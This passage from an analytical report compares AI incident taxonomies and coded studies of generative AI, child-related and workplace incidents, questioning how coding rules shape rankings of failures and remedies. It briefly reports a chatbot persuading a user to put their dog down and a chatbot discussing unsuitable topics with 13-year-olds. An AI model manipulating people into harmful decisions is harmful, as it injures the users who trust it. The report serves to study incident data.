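This is an honest way to handle the thin evidence. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor coded, 51 per cent of the labels were only potential. The average incident had 1.2 goals but 3.8 technical failures, so a count of failures includes many that coders inferred from a few lines of news. In the current totals, "limited dataset" is the most common potential failure, with 26 incidents, but it is not among the five most common known failures. A developer who added known and potential failures together might spend money on data collection because of coders' guesses.

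Earlier labels can also bias later ones, and the confidence marks do not correct for this. If coders consult earlier translation incidents before labelling a new one, an early judgement that translation fails because of skewed data will influence how they label the rest. A strong link between translation and skewed data in the table could then partly reflect the coders' habits. This is a serious weakness in a ranking of causes. It matters less for how the database uses GMF, which is in a checklist tool that retrieves past incidents by goal, technology or failure. A team building a translator can use the tool to decide what to test without knowing how common each failure is.

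GMF is also of little use when the technology worked. The database includes deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people) and other malicious uses, which better training data would not have prevented because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, the harm occurs without any technical fault.

### Who suffered what harm

CSET's taxonomy starts from the harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four conditions for an AI harm: an entity, a harm event or issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Two annotators classified each incident independently. They also recorded the sector, any unequal treatment of a protected group, and how much a human supervised the system.

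The harmed entity in incident 72 is easy to identify, and so is the harm, a wrongful arrest, but the type of harm is less obvious. CSET separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of civil rights. An arrest is observable, but it would probably count as intangible harm unless the man was hurt or lost wages. Anyone who filtered the database for tangible harm, which CSET considers easier to detect and to analyse consistently, could miss this incident.

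The sector is also debatable, because Facebook deployed the translator in information and communication but the damage happened in law enforcement. The level of autonomy depends on the same choice, since the software translated Facebook posts without supervision but gave the police information that a human chose to act on. An analyst comparing sectors needs a rule for such cases, because general-purpose AI products often fail in sectors other than their developer's.

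The definition of harm can also change how sectors compare. The charts show counts for all the incidents CSET coded and for those that met its four conditions. The percentages here are calculated from those counts.

| Sector | All coded incidents | Met CSET's definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
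| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |

Law enforcement and health rank equally in the first column, but under the stricter definition law enforcement has twice as many incidents as health. The numbers are small, but somebody choosing between the two sectors would get a different answer from the same records depending on the definition used.

### Labels from a language model

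The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model instead of human coders to label each incident by cause, risk domain, the purpose of the system and the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, and to rate how severe the harm was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from CSET's work, and the MIT team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The AI Incident Tracker (2025) also took its list of purposes from GMF but, unlike GMF, it doesn't diagnose technical faults.

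Of the three parts of the cause, the intent ("unintentional") and timing ("post-deployment") are straightforward for incident 72, but the responsible entity could be the AI, which mistranslated the post, or the humans who acted on it. The risk domain is even harder to assign because the model has to choose one subdomain, and at least four fit the definitions on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page: lack of capability or robustness, false or misleading information, unequal performance across groups, and overreliance and unsafe use. The EU risk level depends on whether the model assesses the system as a social network's translation feature or as a tool that police used to justify an arrest.

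In the following table the GMF labels are Pittaras and McGregor's own. The other two rows apply the published definitions to the press accounts.

| Scheme | Labels for incident 72 | What the labels hide |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Translation; neural network and distributional learning; distributional bias and limited training data | The arrest, and the police's reliance on the translation |
| CSET | An identifiable man; wrongful arrest, probably intangible; law enforcement or information and communication | Why the translation was wrong |
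| MIT tracker | Unintentional and post-deployment; caused by AI or humans; one of at least four subdomains; 13 severity ratings | The technical fault, and the subdomains that the model did not choose |

The simplest remedy was probably to have an Arabic speaker read the post before the arrest. GMF has no label that points to this remedy. CSET's autonomy field records that a human was involved but not that he lacked the Arabic to check the output. MIT's "overreliance" comes closest, but only if the model assigns it instead of three other reasonable labels, which it may seldom do. Of the 988 incidents in the database's copy of the MIT labels, 948 fall into five of the seven risk domains. The other two share the remaining 40: human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Overreliance surely contributes to AI failures more often than these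 figures suggest. The invented citations in Mata's case, for example, could count as false information or as overreliance.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of how reliably language models classify incidents. Two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The team measured agreement on severity with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two experts' agreement was only 0.31 on severity, which is "fair" on the usual scale, and 0.56 on the EU risk level. Several models matched or exceeded the experts on severity, risk domain and cause. The EU levels were much harder, and four of the eight models did worse than chance on them. After the team rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the experts' agreement on all five sets of labels.

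That result may overstate how well the models would do on new incidents, because the team rewrote the instructions and tested them on the same ten incidents. The comparison also favoured the models. The team compared the experts with each other, but compared the models with the answers the experts agreed on after discussion, which were probably less erratic than either expert's first attempt. Most importantly, the experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, so matching it is a low standard. If two specialists can't agree how bad an incident was, a chart of severity by sector is weak evidence, whether people or models rate the incidents. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* placed 35 per cent of incidents in the EU's "high risk" level, a figure that deserves similar caution.

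The main argument for automated labeling is that it saves expert time. An expert took three to five minutes to code an incident with GMF when suitable labels existed, and 20 to 30 minutes when new ones had to be created. CSET's labels stop in 2024, before many current uses of AI, whereas a language model can relabel the whole database whenever the definitions change. A sensible compromise would be to have the model label every incident and people check those relevant to a particular decision.

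### Collecting incidents automatically

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has automated the collection as well. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, roughly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database. Users can filter them by industry, type of harm, affected group and the AI system's task, such as generating content or interacting with users as a chatbot. These categories cover nearly everything a failure map needs, but the monitor has no category for what went wrong.

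According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and a small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. If two of three articles describe a danger and one describes actual harm, the event becomes a hazard. Another model uses three leading articles to write the summary and assign labels such as industry and harm.

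Under this procedure, an entry may record a warning about AI rather than a failure. On 2 December 2026 the monitor recorded Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity as a hazard, with death as the type of harm. Four entries from the first two days of that month are labelled "financial and insurance services". They concern a British minister's advice to keep two bank accounts, warnings from the Swiss financial regulator and the Danish central bank, and a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices. None describes an AI failure at a financial firm. Someone who counted entries by industry without separating hazards from incidents would partly be measuring how often prominent people and institutions express concern about that industry.

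Automatic collection can also count the same event twice. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. An entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns Anthropic's 2025 settlement of $1.5 billion over pirated books. A new article about one Croatian author appears to have prompted the entry. Long-running scandals and lawsuits will therefore tend to gain more entries than faults that are covered for only a day.

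The monitor can show incidents as a percentage of all news events about AI. By that measure, incidents have declined even as they received more coverage. The percentage corrects for growing press interest in AI, but it does not measure how often AI fails per use.

### What the public record misses

Both collections depend mostly on people reporting failures to the press. Incident 72 became public because police arrested a man. Quartz reported at the time that Facebook translated about 4.5 billion posts a day, but the public record does not show what share of those translations were wrong.

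Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents from systems that generate video, voices or images has grown to around half, and that the share it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The falling share could mean that AI became more reliable. It could equally mean that a surge in deepfake stories reduced the other categories' shares, since shares must add up to 100 per cent. Distinguishing between these explanations would require at least the yearly number of robustness failures.

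Harm that builds up slowly hardly appears at all. The MIT team says its severity scale covers individual incidents and so leaves out diffuse harms such as job losses from automation. The AI Incident Database does accept some harms to society as a whole, such as Incident 348, in which YouTube allegedly recommended election-fraud videos more often to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues consider such cases among the most pressing to identify but also the hardest to analyse, because it may be impossible to point to one person the system harmed. A ranking based on incident counts will therefore favour interventions against sudden, visible failures, even where gradual ones do more damage.

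The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Incident 434 is a multi-car pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla reportedly braked without warning. Incident 711 is an official investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Each adds one to the total. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped to wrongly accuse families of fraud, is also a single incident, although it harmed many families and led to the government's resignation. Splitting it by family would make the Netherlands and public administration look far more dangerous. The editors have proposed recording repeated failures of one system as "variants" of a known incident, which would at least keep repeat failures separate from the count of distinct incidents. The number of people harmed would be more useful for deciding what to fix, but the sources often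 lack it.

Company disclosures might fill some of these gaps. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how much these disclosures overlap with the database. Of 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026, they matched 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's main filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, for the 12 months after each incident.

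Chincholikar and Chawla could identify the incident itself in only four cases, or 1.3 per cent. In three more, the filings mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications, so they treat the total of seven as an upper bound. For 278 of the remaining 300 incidents, the companies discussed AI risk in general terms, but only 84 of these discussions matched the incident in both technology and kind of harm. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 incidents in full and found no missed disclosures.

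Most of the disclosed incidents had cost a lot of money or reached a court or regulator. Zillow reported a charge of about $304 million when it closed its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content led to such a disclosure, nor did any of the 57 generative AI errors. A failure map built from these filings would put property prices and driverless cars near the top and leave out chatbots.

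This does not show that the companies broke the law. Securities rules require them to disclose what matters to investors, and an incident can be serious for its victim without affecting a large company's finances. The sample is narrow because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and the study excluded another 243 because they involved private companies. The study also measures the overlap in only one direction, since it began with incidents that were already public. Starting from failures that companies disclosed and checking how many the database had recorded would better show what the database misses.

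## Which failures lead to which harms: 499 generative AI incidents

The AI Incident Database's separate taxonomies make it hard to link failures to harms. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by recording the failure, the harm and the people harmed together for 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. In most incidents the failure was in how somebody used the system, and most of the harm fell on people who were not using it. These two findings describe the incidents reasonably well, although the coding rules probably exaggerate both. Li and colleagues' conclusion that non-technical remedies, such as public education and regulation, deserve priority is harder to defend.

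### Starting from products that do not work

Li and colleagues took their list of failures from an earlier taxonomy in which users hardly appear. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, objected that debates about AI ethics tend to assume that the products work. They started with more than 800 cases in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and kept the 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted these into four groups:

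- **Impossible tasks**, such as predicting from a face whether someone is a criminal.
- **Engineering failures**, such as Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose designers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors.
- **Failures after deployment**, such as a Google search that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do.
- **Communication failures**, such as a start-up that sold AI bookkeeping while dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

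Raji and colleagues looked mainly to consumer protection law for a remedy. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading product claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. That remedy suits their sample because they excluded harm done with products that worked. They also thought many fears about misuse were premature, since a product has to work before anyone can misuse it effectively.

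Li and colleagues split the old category of implementation failures into hallucination, failures of common sense, and failures to meet the norms of a setting, such as producing gibberish. They also added four failures of use, since many generative AI systems worked well enough to be misused by the time they coded the incidents. Malicious use means using AI to harm others. Undisclosed or unwelcome use means using it where people expect human work. Improper use means relying on it for professional work without checking the output, and contested use covers disputes over whether anyone used AI.

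Raji and colleagues had a category for missing safety features, which included a smoke detector that a chance movement could switch off because it had no failsafe. None of the 14 new failure modes clearly covers a safeguard that nobody built. The closest in the new taxonomy is "failure of safety guardrails", which covers a safety feature that fails or creates a new problem.

### How the researchers coded an incident

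The 499 incidents come from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, with duplicates removed. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's monitor because it collects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. Two researchers practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. Li and colleagues report no kappa or similar measure of how well the two agreed before discussion.

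Each incident's record lists the type of output, up to two affected parties, up to two harms and every failure mode that contributed. In a conference talk, *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth (2025) work through the case of Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer who cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They list the failure modes as hallucination and improper use, the harms as damage to reputation and to civil liberties, and the affected parties as Crabill and his client. These choices are reasonable, but the limit of two affected parties leaves out the court and the other side, which bore much of the burden in Mata's case.

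If an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the scale of the affected party. A harm to society would therefore tend to displace a harm to one user, which biases the results towards finding that users suffer less than others. Where reports did not establish whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst, so their counts include some harm that may never have happened. For example, one user put their dog down after a chatbot persuaded them to, and the researchers coded the case as though the decision had been wrong.

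### Which failures accompany which harms

Use-related failures appear in 301 of the 499 incidents, development-related failures in 118, design-related failures in 112 and release-related failures in 9. Malicious use is the most common failure mode, with 198 incidents, followed by problematic data collection with 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use with 80 and hallucination with 56. Improper use, which includes cases where lawyers don't check their citations, appears in 23.

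The researchers found 41 different harms and grouped them into 12 categories. The table shows seven of these, each with a failure mode that often accompanied it.

| Harm category | Times coded | Common failure mode | Typical incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Malicious use | A fraudster imitates an executive's voice |
| Political and economic | 106 | Malicious use | A fake image misrepresents a politician |
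| Societal and cultural | 80 | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | A publisher replaces an artist with AI |
| Psychological | 69 | Malicious use | Someone makes sexual images of a person without their knowledge |
| Financial and business | 62 | Malicious use | A scam advert uses a dead doctor's likeness |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Problematic data collection | A developer gathers personal data from the internet |
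| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Hallucination | A litigant gives a court invented citations |

The broad "autonomy" category consists almost entirely of impersonation (108 cases) and the loss of copyright or of rights over one's own likeness (69). Physical harm, the main concern of safety engineering, appears only 9 times, including 5 cases of loss of life.

All but one of the autonomy harms fell on people or organisations other than the user. Political and economic harms fell on society as a whole, again with one exception. Reputational harm was the only category that tended to affect users or developers, and hallucination was the failure mode most often linked to harm in that group. Reducing hallucination would therefore mainly protect AI users, while action against deepfakes would mainly protect non-users.

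Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Malicious use means harming others, so the 198 incidents of malicious use (40 per cent of the total) were bound to have victims other than the user. The finding still matters for policy, because a person who uses AI to defraud someone has no reason to report the problem or want it fixed.

The main failures also vary by type of output. Text systems account for 219 incidents, and hallucination is a prominent failure among them. Malicious use ranks first for images, video, audio and systems that combine several types of output. A company that runs a text chatbot would be unwise to base its priorities on the overall ranking, because fake pictures and voices strongly influence it.

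### From the counts to a choice of remedy

Li and colleagues prefer non-technical remedies for two reasons. First, generative AI mostly benefits its users and developers, while other people bear most of the recorded harm. Developers therefore have little incentive to prevent it, and outside bodies will have to provide one. Second, some harms need two failures at once. A court receives an invented citation only if the model invents it and the lawyer fails to check, so preventing either failure prevents the harm. Li and colleagues recommend teaching the public what AI can and cannot do, and tightening the rules for tools that create sexual images of real people. They also recommend tracking where content came from and detecting synthetic content, but these are technical measures and don't fit well with their general preference for non-technical ones.

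The first step is sound and resembles the usual case for regulating pollution. The second step applies to fewer incidents than it may seem. The counts for the 14 failure modes add up to 557, only 58 more than the number of incidents. If every incident has at least one failure mode, then at least 441 of the 499 were coded with exactly one, so they have no second recorded failure to prevent.

Education is also a poor remedy for many of these incidents. It might have helped the Canadian lawyer who said she did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases, but hers is one of only 23 incidents of improper use. The people behind the 198 malicious incidents generally knew what they were doing. Teaching the public to recognise a cloned voice could protect some targets of fraud, but it does not help a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude image of her. Li and colleagues make a similar point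 about safety labels on AI products, which they note will rarely reach the people harmed by someone else's use.

A more basic problem is that changing the software may still be the easiest way to prevent a use-related failure. The coding scheme records the issue that contributed "most proximally" to the harm, which in misuse cases is nearly always a person's decision. Li and Bickersteth describe two men in China who used doctored videos to fool the tax authority's facial recognition system and issued fake invoices worth 500 million yuan (about $76 million). They list malicious use as the only failure mode, but the authority's identity check also failed, and improving that check is surely a more promising remedy than trying to dissuade fraudsters.

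The lack of a category for absent safeguards makes this problem worse. An image app that will undress anyone in a photograph has no safeguard that could fail, so the incident counts only as a use-related failure. If the researchers had been able to record a missing safeguard in every case of malicious use, development-related failures could have risen from 118 to around 300, level with use-related ones. That is an upper limit, since some malicious users got past safeguards that did exist. Even so, the ranking depends heavily on whether a missing safeguard counts as a failure.

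Stopping misuse in the model can also be hard. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake sexual images, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. It may be better to intervene at the app, the shop that distributes it or the payment company. A law could require any of them to act, so a non-technical intervention may work by forcing a technical one. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analyses 202 privacy and ethical incidents, traces many of them to poor decisions by organisations. This also supports non-technical remedies, but for companies rather than the public.

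Li and colleagues became more cautious about causation after their May 2025 preprint, which said that most incidents were "caused by" use-related issues. The published version instead says "associated with", describes the analysis as strictly correlative, and suggests using it to decide where a more rigorous method, such as FMEA, is worth the effort.

They also warn that the press may over-report deepfakes. Malicious use has about three and a half times as many recorded incidents as hallucination, so if a malicious incident is more than three and a half times as likely to be recorded, hallucination is actually more common. That seems quite possible, since the press is more likely to cover a faked video of a politician than an invented figure in an office report.

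### Whether AI mostly harms its users

An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), came to nearly the opposite conclusion about who suffers. Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents by type of harm, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most were not malicious. Harm to autonomy was the most common kind in both studies.

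Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the technology, since the earlier study covered all kinds of AI, not just generative AI. As support, they cite a study of speech generators by Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in which most harms also fell on people other than the user. But that study drew on only 35 incidents, and speech generators are well suited to impersonation, so it is weak evidence about generative AI that writes text.

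The cases Raji and colleagues collected suggest another explanation. Michigan's fraud-detection system wrongly accused more than 20,000 people claiming unemployment benefit. A tenant-screening product gave Davone Jackson a false arrest record, which kept him out of low-income housing. Police arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match. The users in these cases, none of which involved generative AI, were a state agency, a landlord and the police. Li and colleagues define "interacting" as dealing with a system directly and intentionally, so all these victims would probably count as bystanders. A looser definition could treat a benefit claimant as someone who interacts with the system that assesses the claim.

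The two studies' results may therefore differ partly because the studies define interacting with AI differently. One study also used language models to code incidents while the other used people, and they had different rules for choosing among harms. Applying Li and colleagues' codebook to a sample of incidents without generative AI would show how much of the difference is real. Until then, the difference is weak evidence that generative AI has changed who gets hurt, though the abundance of deepfakes makes some change likely.

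### One primary failure per incident: 1,331 cases involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to a larger set of 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. They used a different coding rule, giving each incident one primary failure mode, the one most directly involved in the harm, along with one harm to the individual and one to the wider population. The OECD monitor, which Li and colleagues had excluded, supplied 1,143 of the incidents. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates and purely speculative reports, but they caution that one product can still generate many entries.

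Failures of deployment, organisation and oversight account for 779 incidents (59 per cent), misuse for 297 (22 per cent), technical failures of the model for 196 (15 per cent) and data-handling failures for 59 (4 per cent). Jiao and colleagues conclude that the most commonly reported harms cannot be anticipated by testing the model alone. They recommend age checks, consent before a system depicts a real person, and limits on features that encourage emotional attachment.

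Much of this result depends on one category, "violation of contextual norms". It is the most common failure mode, with 398 incidents, and Jiao and colleagues treat it as a deployment failure. Li and colleagues place their own, narrower version of contextual norms in their development category. If Jiao and colleagues had counted theirs as technical, technical failures would lead with 594 incidents and deployment failures would fall to 381. Their example is My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its messaging app and that discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They call this a violation of norms rather than a defect in the model. But the app had the registered age, and the chatbot could have avoided the problem by refusing those topics to 13-year-olds. It is largely a matter of terminology whether that would be a change to the deployment or to the model.

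The coders also found the failure modes hard to apply. On 150 incidents that two people coded separately, agreement on the failure mode was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional. Coders had the most trouble separating violations of norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Most of these confusions were within the broad groups, so the group totals are probably more reliable than the counts for single failure modes.

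The most useful part of the study is its discussion of three cases, in which Jiao and colleagues ask who held the control point, meaning who could have stopped the harm.

| Case | Primary failure mode | Control point |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nude images of classmates with an app (2023) | Malicious use | The app, which could have required consent or refused to make the images |
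| A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot (2024) | Overreliance or misleading human-like design | The chatbot's designers, who could have assessed whole conversations and referred him to crisis help |
| A weapons detector near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him (2025) | Poor reliability | The school, which could have had a person confirm the alert first |

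The failure mode points directly to who could have stopped the harm only in the Character.AI case. In Almendralejo, the better control was in the app, but "malicious use" suggests acting against the pupils. A person looking at the image would have been a simple safeguard near Baltimore, whereas "poor reliability" suggests a more accurate detector, which would still sometimes be wrong. Jiao and colleagues say elsewhere that the broad group of a failure determines who can intervene, and they assign technical failures to developers, but their own Baltimore case is a good counterexample.

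### How the coding rule changes the priorities

Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents involving children. The most common primary failure modes among them are violation of contextual norms (138), malicious use (100) and breaches of regulation or governance rules (78). Each incident has only one primary label, so one recorded as a breach of regulation may also have involved someone who set out to exploit a child. Malicious use was therefore involved in at least 100 incidents, and possibly many more. These counts do not support the inference by Jiao and colleagues that controls on misuse alone would miss most of the incidents.

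Li and colleagues' rule avoids this loss when coders use it. Crabill's invented citations count under both hallucination and improper use, so both the developer and the legal profession can see a failure they might prevent. If coders could assign only one label and put a dozen such court cases under improper use, hallucination would fall from 56 incidents to 44 and improper use would stay at 23, although the models had invented just as much.

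With a single label, coders have to identify the main problem, and an incident with a long press report can't count five times while a briefly reported one counts once. A single label also suits a regulator who wants to divide cases between departments. Several labels are better for choosing an intervention, provided that coders look for contributing failures as carefully as they look for the most obvious one. Few incidents in Li and colleagues' data have a second label, which suggests that the coders often stopped looking once they had identified the person who misused the system.

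A separate field for the control point would help more than either rule. Coders would list each step that could plausibly have stopped the incident and who could have taken it, and one incident could count towards several interventions. The Almendralejo incident would then count towards consent checks in image apps, even though its failure mode is malicious use. Jiao and colleagues did not record the provider, deployer or harmed party for their 1,331 incidents, so they can identify who held the control point in three cases but not how often it was the developer, the school or the platform. Both teams have published their coded incidents, and adding this field to a random sample of a hundred would take a modest amount of work.

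## Workplace incidents matched to occupational tasks

Li and colleagues recorded what the AI produced, what went wrong and who suffered, but not what job the system was doing. An employer needs to know this too, because the right check for case research may be useless for payroll. Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023), in *How Does AI Fail Us?*, made an early attempt to connect failures with tasks. They used software to help find patterns in 466 reported incidents between 2013 and 2023, and identified six failure modes: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment. Four propositions link these modes to types of task that AI performs, but they are hypotheses offered as a framework for future research, not measured rates. An employer would also have to work out which of its staff's duties correspond to each type of AI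 task.

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) matched incidents to a government catalogue of work tasks, then assessed whether each AI system had behaved as people who do that work would want. They concluded that a mismatch between the system's behaviour and workers' preferences caused about 84 per cent of the incidents, and that developers' preferences could account for 74 per cent of the mismatched tasks. Matching incidents to tasks is useful, but both percentages are much weaker than they sound.

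### From a news report to a job task

The catalogue is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network. It divides 923 occupations into 18,796 tasks, each described in a line or so. For example, one of an art director's tasks is to formulate basic layout designs. O\*NET also records how often people do each task and whether it is central to the occupation.

The catalogue's 18,796 tasks were too many to survey workers about, so De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used a shorter list that Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had made for *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, a study of which tasks people find meaningful. Ranjit and colleagues first kept mainly tasks that people can do on a computer, with exceptions for fields such as nursing and teaching, which left 10,131. They then limited the list to occupations whose workers they could recruit online and took at most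 ten tasks from each, favouring frequent tasks and those AI was likely to affect. This left 2,078 tasks, and they kept the 171 that at least three recruited workers knew very well. These cover 22 occupations and make up less than 1 per cent of the catalogue.

The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which held 1,256 in November 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify those that involved a worker or an organisation using AI to do or manage a job. The instructions excluded malicious use, as well as failures that affected only customers or the public. For each workplace incident, GPT-5 then rated candidate tasks from 0, if the reports did not mention AI doing the task, to 3, if the use of AI in that task was the main source of the incident. The researchers kept only the pairings of an incident with a task that were rated 3, and they call each one a "task occurrence". An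 incident can have several.

| Stage | Incidents | Distinct tasks | Task occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,256 | 18,796 | – |
| Workplace incidents and surveyed tasks | 286 | 171 | – |
| Incidents matched to at least one task | 214 | 93 | 482 |
| Mismatch judged to have caused the incident | 179 | 84 | 378 |

The third row leaves out 72 workplace incidents because they fitted none of the 171 tasks. (The study's text gives 66, but its totals imply 72.) It also leaves out 78 tasks that appeared in no incident, but their absence does not show that they are safe. Excluding malicious use removes the most common failure mode in Li and colleagues' data, so this map can help an employer choose and design tools but not defend against fraudsters.

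The researchers revised the model's instructions until it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. To test the first step, two of them independently judged which of 100 random incidents had happened at work, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.79. After they settled their differences, the model's agreement with their answers was 0.66. They added exclusions to the instructions to address the main sources of error, and agreement on the same 100 incidents rose to 0.85. In the task-matching step, the model had often chosen plausible tasks from the wrong sector. Requiring the sector to match raised its agreement with the researchers from 0.76 to 0.97, compared with 0.89 between the researchers themselves.

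These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. As in the MIT tracker's pilot, the researchers tested the new instructions on the same incidents that had exposed the old ones' faults. For the tasks, they also read the model's answers and marked whether they agreed, instead of coding the incidents themselves. People tend to accept plausible answers, so the 0.97 partly measures how plausible the model's choices looked. The matching should still be reliable for obvious cases, such as a lawyer who used a chatbot to find precedents.

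### Asking what workers wanted

To explain the failures, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues described each system with 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical, fast or explainable, and strict or tolerant. Eight pairs come from research on how people judge whether AI suits a job. Ranjit and colleagues added the other four, which include explainability and openness to challenge.

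The preferences come from Ranjit and colleagues' surveys of 202 workers and 197 developers in the United States. The workers rated tasks from their own line of work on a five-point scale. For drafting a legal case, for example, they rated how far an AI system should bring new ideas rather than follow familiar approaches. Each developer rated ten tasks from the same pool based on how they would design a system for them. At least three workers and three developers rated each task.

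The language model then used the news reports to answer two questions about each trait. For example, the first question was whether the system was too imaginative when the worker needed it to be practical. The second, a counterfactual question, was whether the incident would still have happened if the system had not been imaginative. This mismatch counted as a cause if the model answered yes to the first question and no to the second, and if the surveyed workers preferred a practical system for that task.

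### Which traits appeared in which jobs

By this test, mismatches caused 179 of the 214 incidents. The share was 97 per cent in the legal sector, 90 per cent in engineering, 89 per cent in both education and creative work, and 81 per cent in data analysis. The table shows how often some of the mismatches appeared among the mismatched task occurrences, each of which can have more than one mismatch.

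| The system was | Workers wanted it to be | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (fast and simple, even if less perfect) | Precise (highly skilled) | 58.8% |
| Simple | Insightful and comprehensive | 26.9% |
| General (treats everyone the same) | Personalised | 24.1% |
| Strict | Tolerant | 10.8% |
| Imaginative | Practical | 9.9% |
| Tolerant | Strict | 8.6% |
| Polite, even if not fully honest | Straightforward | 0.4% |

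The wording of the first pair largely explains why it leads. A system that caused an incident was almost by definition "less perfect" than its user needed, and few incidents could happen because a system was too skilled. The 58.8 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects the fact that the AI made mistakes. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues point out that most mismatches run in only one direction, but the definitions of this pair leave little room for the reverse. The strict and tolerant pair is more informative, because either trait can be a fault and the incidents divide fairly evenly between them.

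The mismatches differ by sector. In law, imaginative systems account for 33 task occurrences, most of the total for that trait across all sectors. In human resources, systems that made fast decisions without explaining them account for 11. In education, six involved a system for routine work used on a task that needed a more complex one. Fast systems have caused a declining share of the mismatches over time, while mismatches involving imaginative systems have become more common since 2022. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues suggest that explainable AI has improved and that generative AI brought new errors. The explanation about generative AI is convincing, but the one about explainable AI is less so because, as with the MIT tracker's data, a declining share need not mean fewer failures.

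### Invented cases in Johannesburg

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1139* concerns an urgent 2025 court case between Northbound Processing and South Africa's diamond and precious metals regulator. Northbound's lawyers cited decisions that did not exist and reportedly admitted that an AI tool called Legal Genius had produced them. According to iAfrica, the tool was marketed as trained on South African law. The acting judge found at least four fictitious citations and referred the junior advocate to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates the profession, but still ruled in Northbound's favour.

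De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues match this incident to the task of gathering and analysing legal research material. Among the incidents involving that task, the system was labelled imaginative (too inventive) in 93 per cent and basic (not precise enough) in 80 per cent. The two labels usually apply to the same incident, since a tool that makes up a precedent fits both.

If the tool had invented no cases, the judge would have had nothing to find. But the advocate also said that he was short of time and that the person who wrote the original draft was away. If he had looked up the citations, the incident would not have happened either. A counterfactual test counts every condition an incident depended on, so a mismatch could be a cause of 84 per cent of incidents while a missing human check was a cause of all of them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves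 room for other causes. They nevertheless write in their summary that the incidents "stem from" mismatches, which suggests that fixing the traits is the main remedy.

### Drivers dismissed by email

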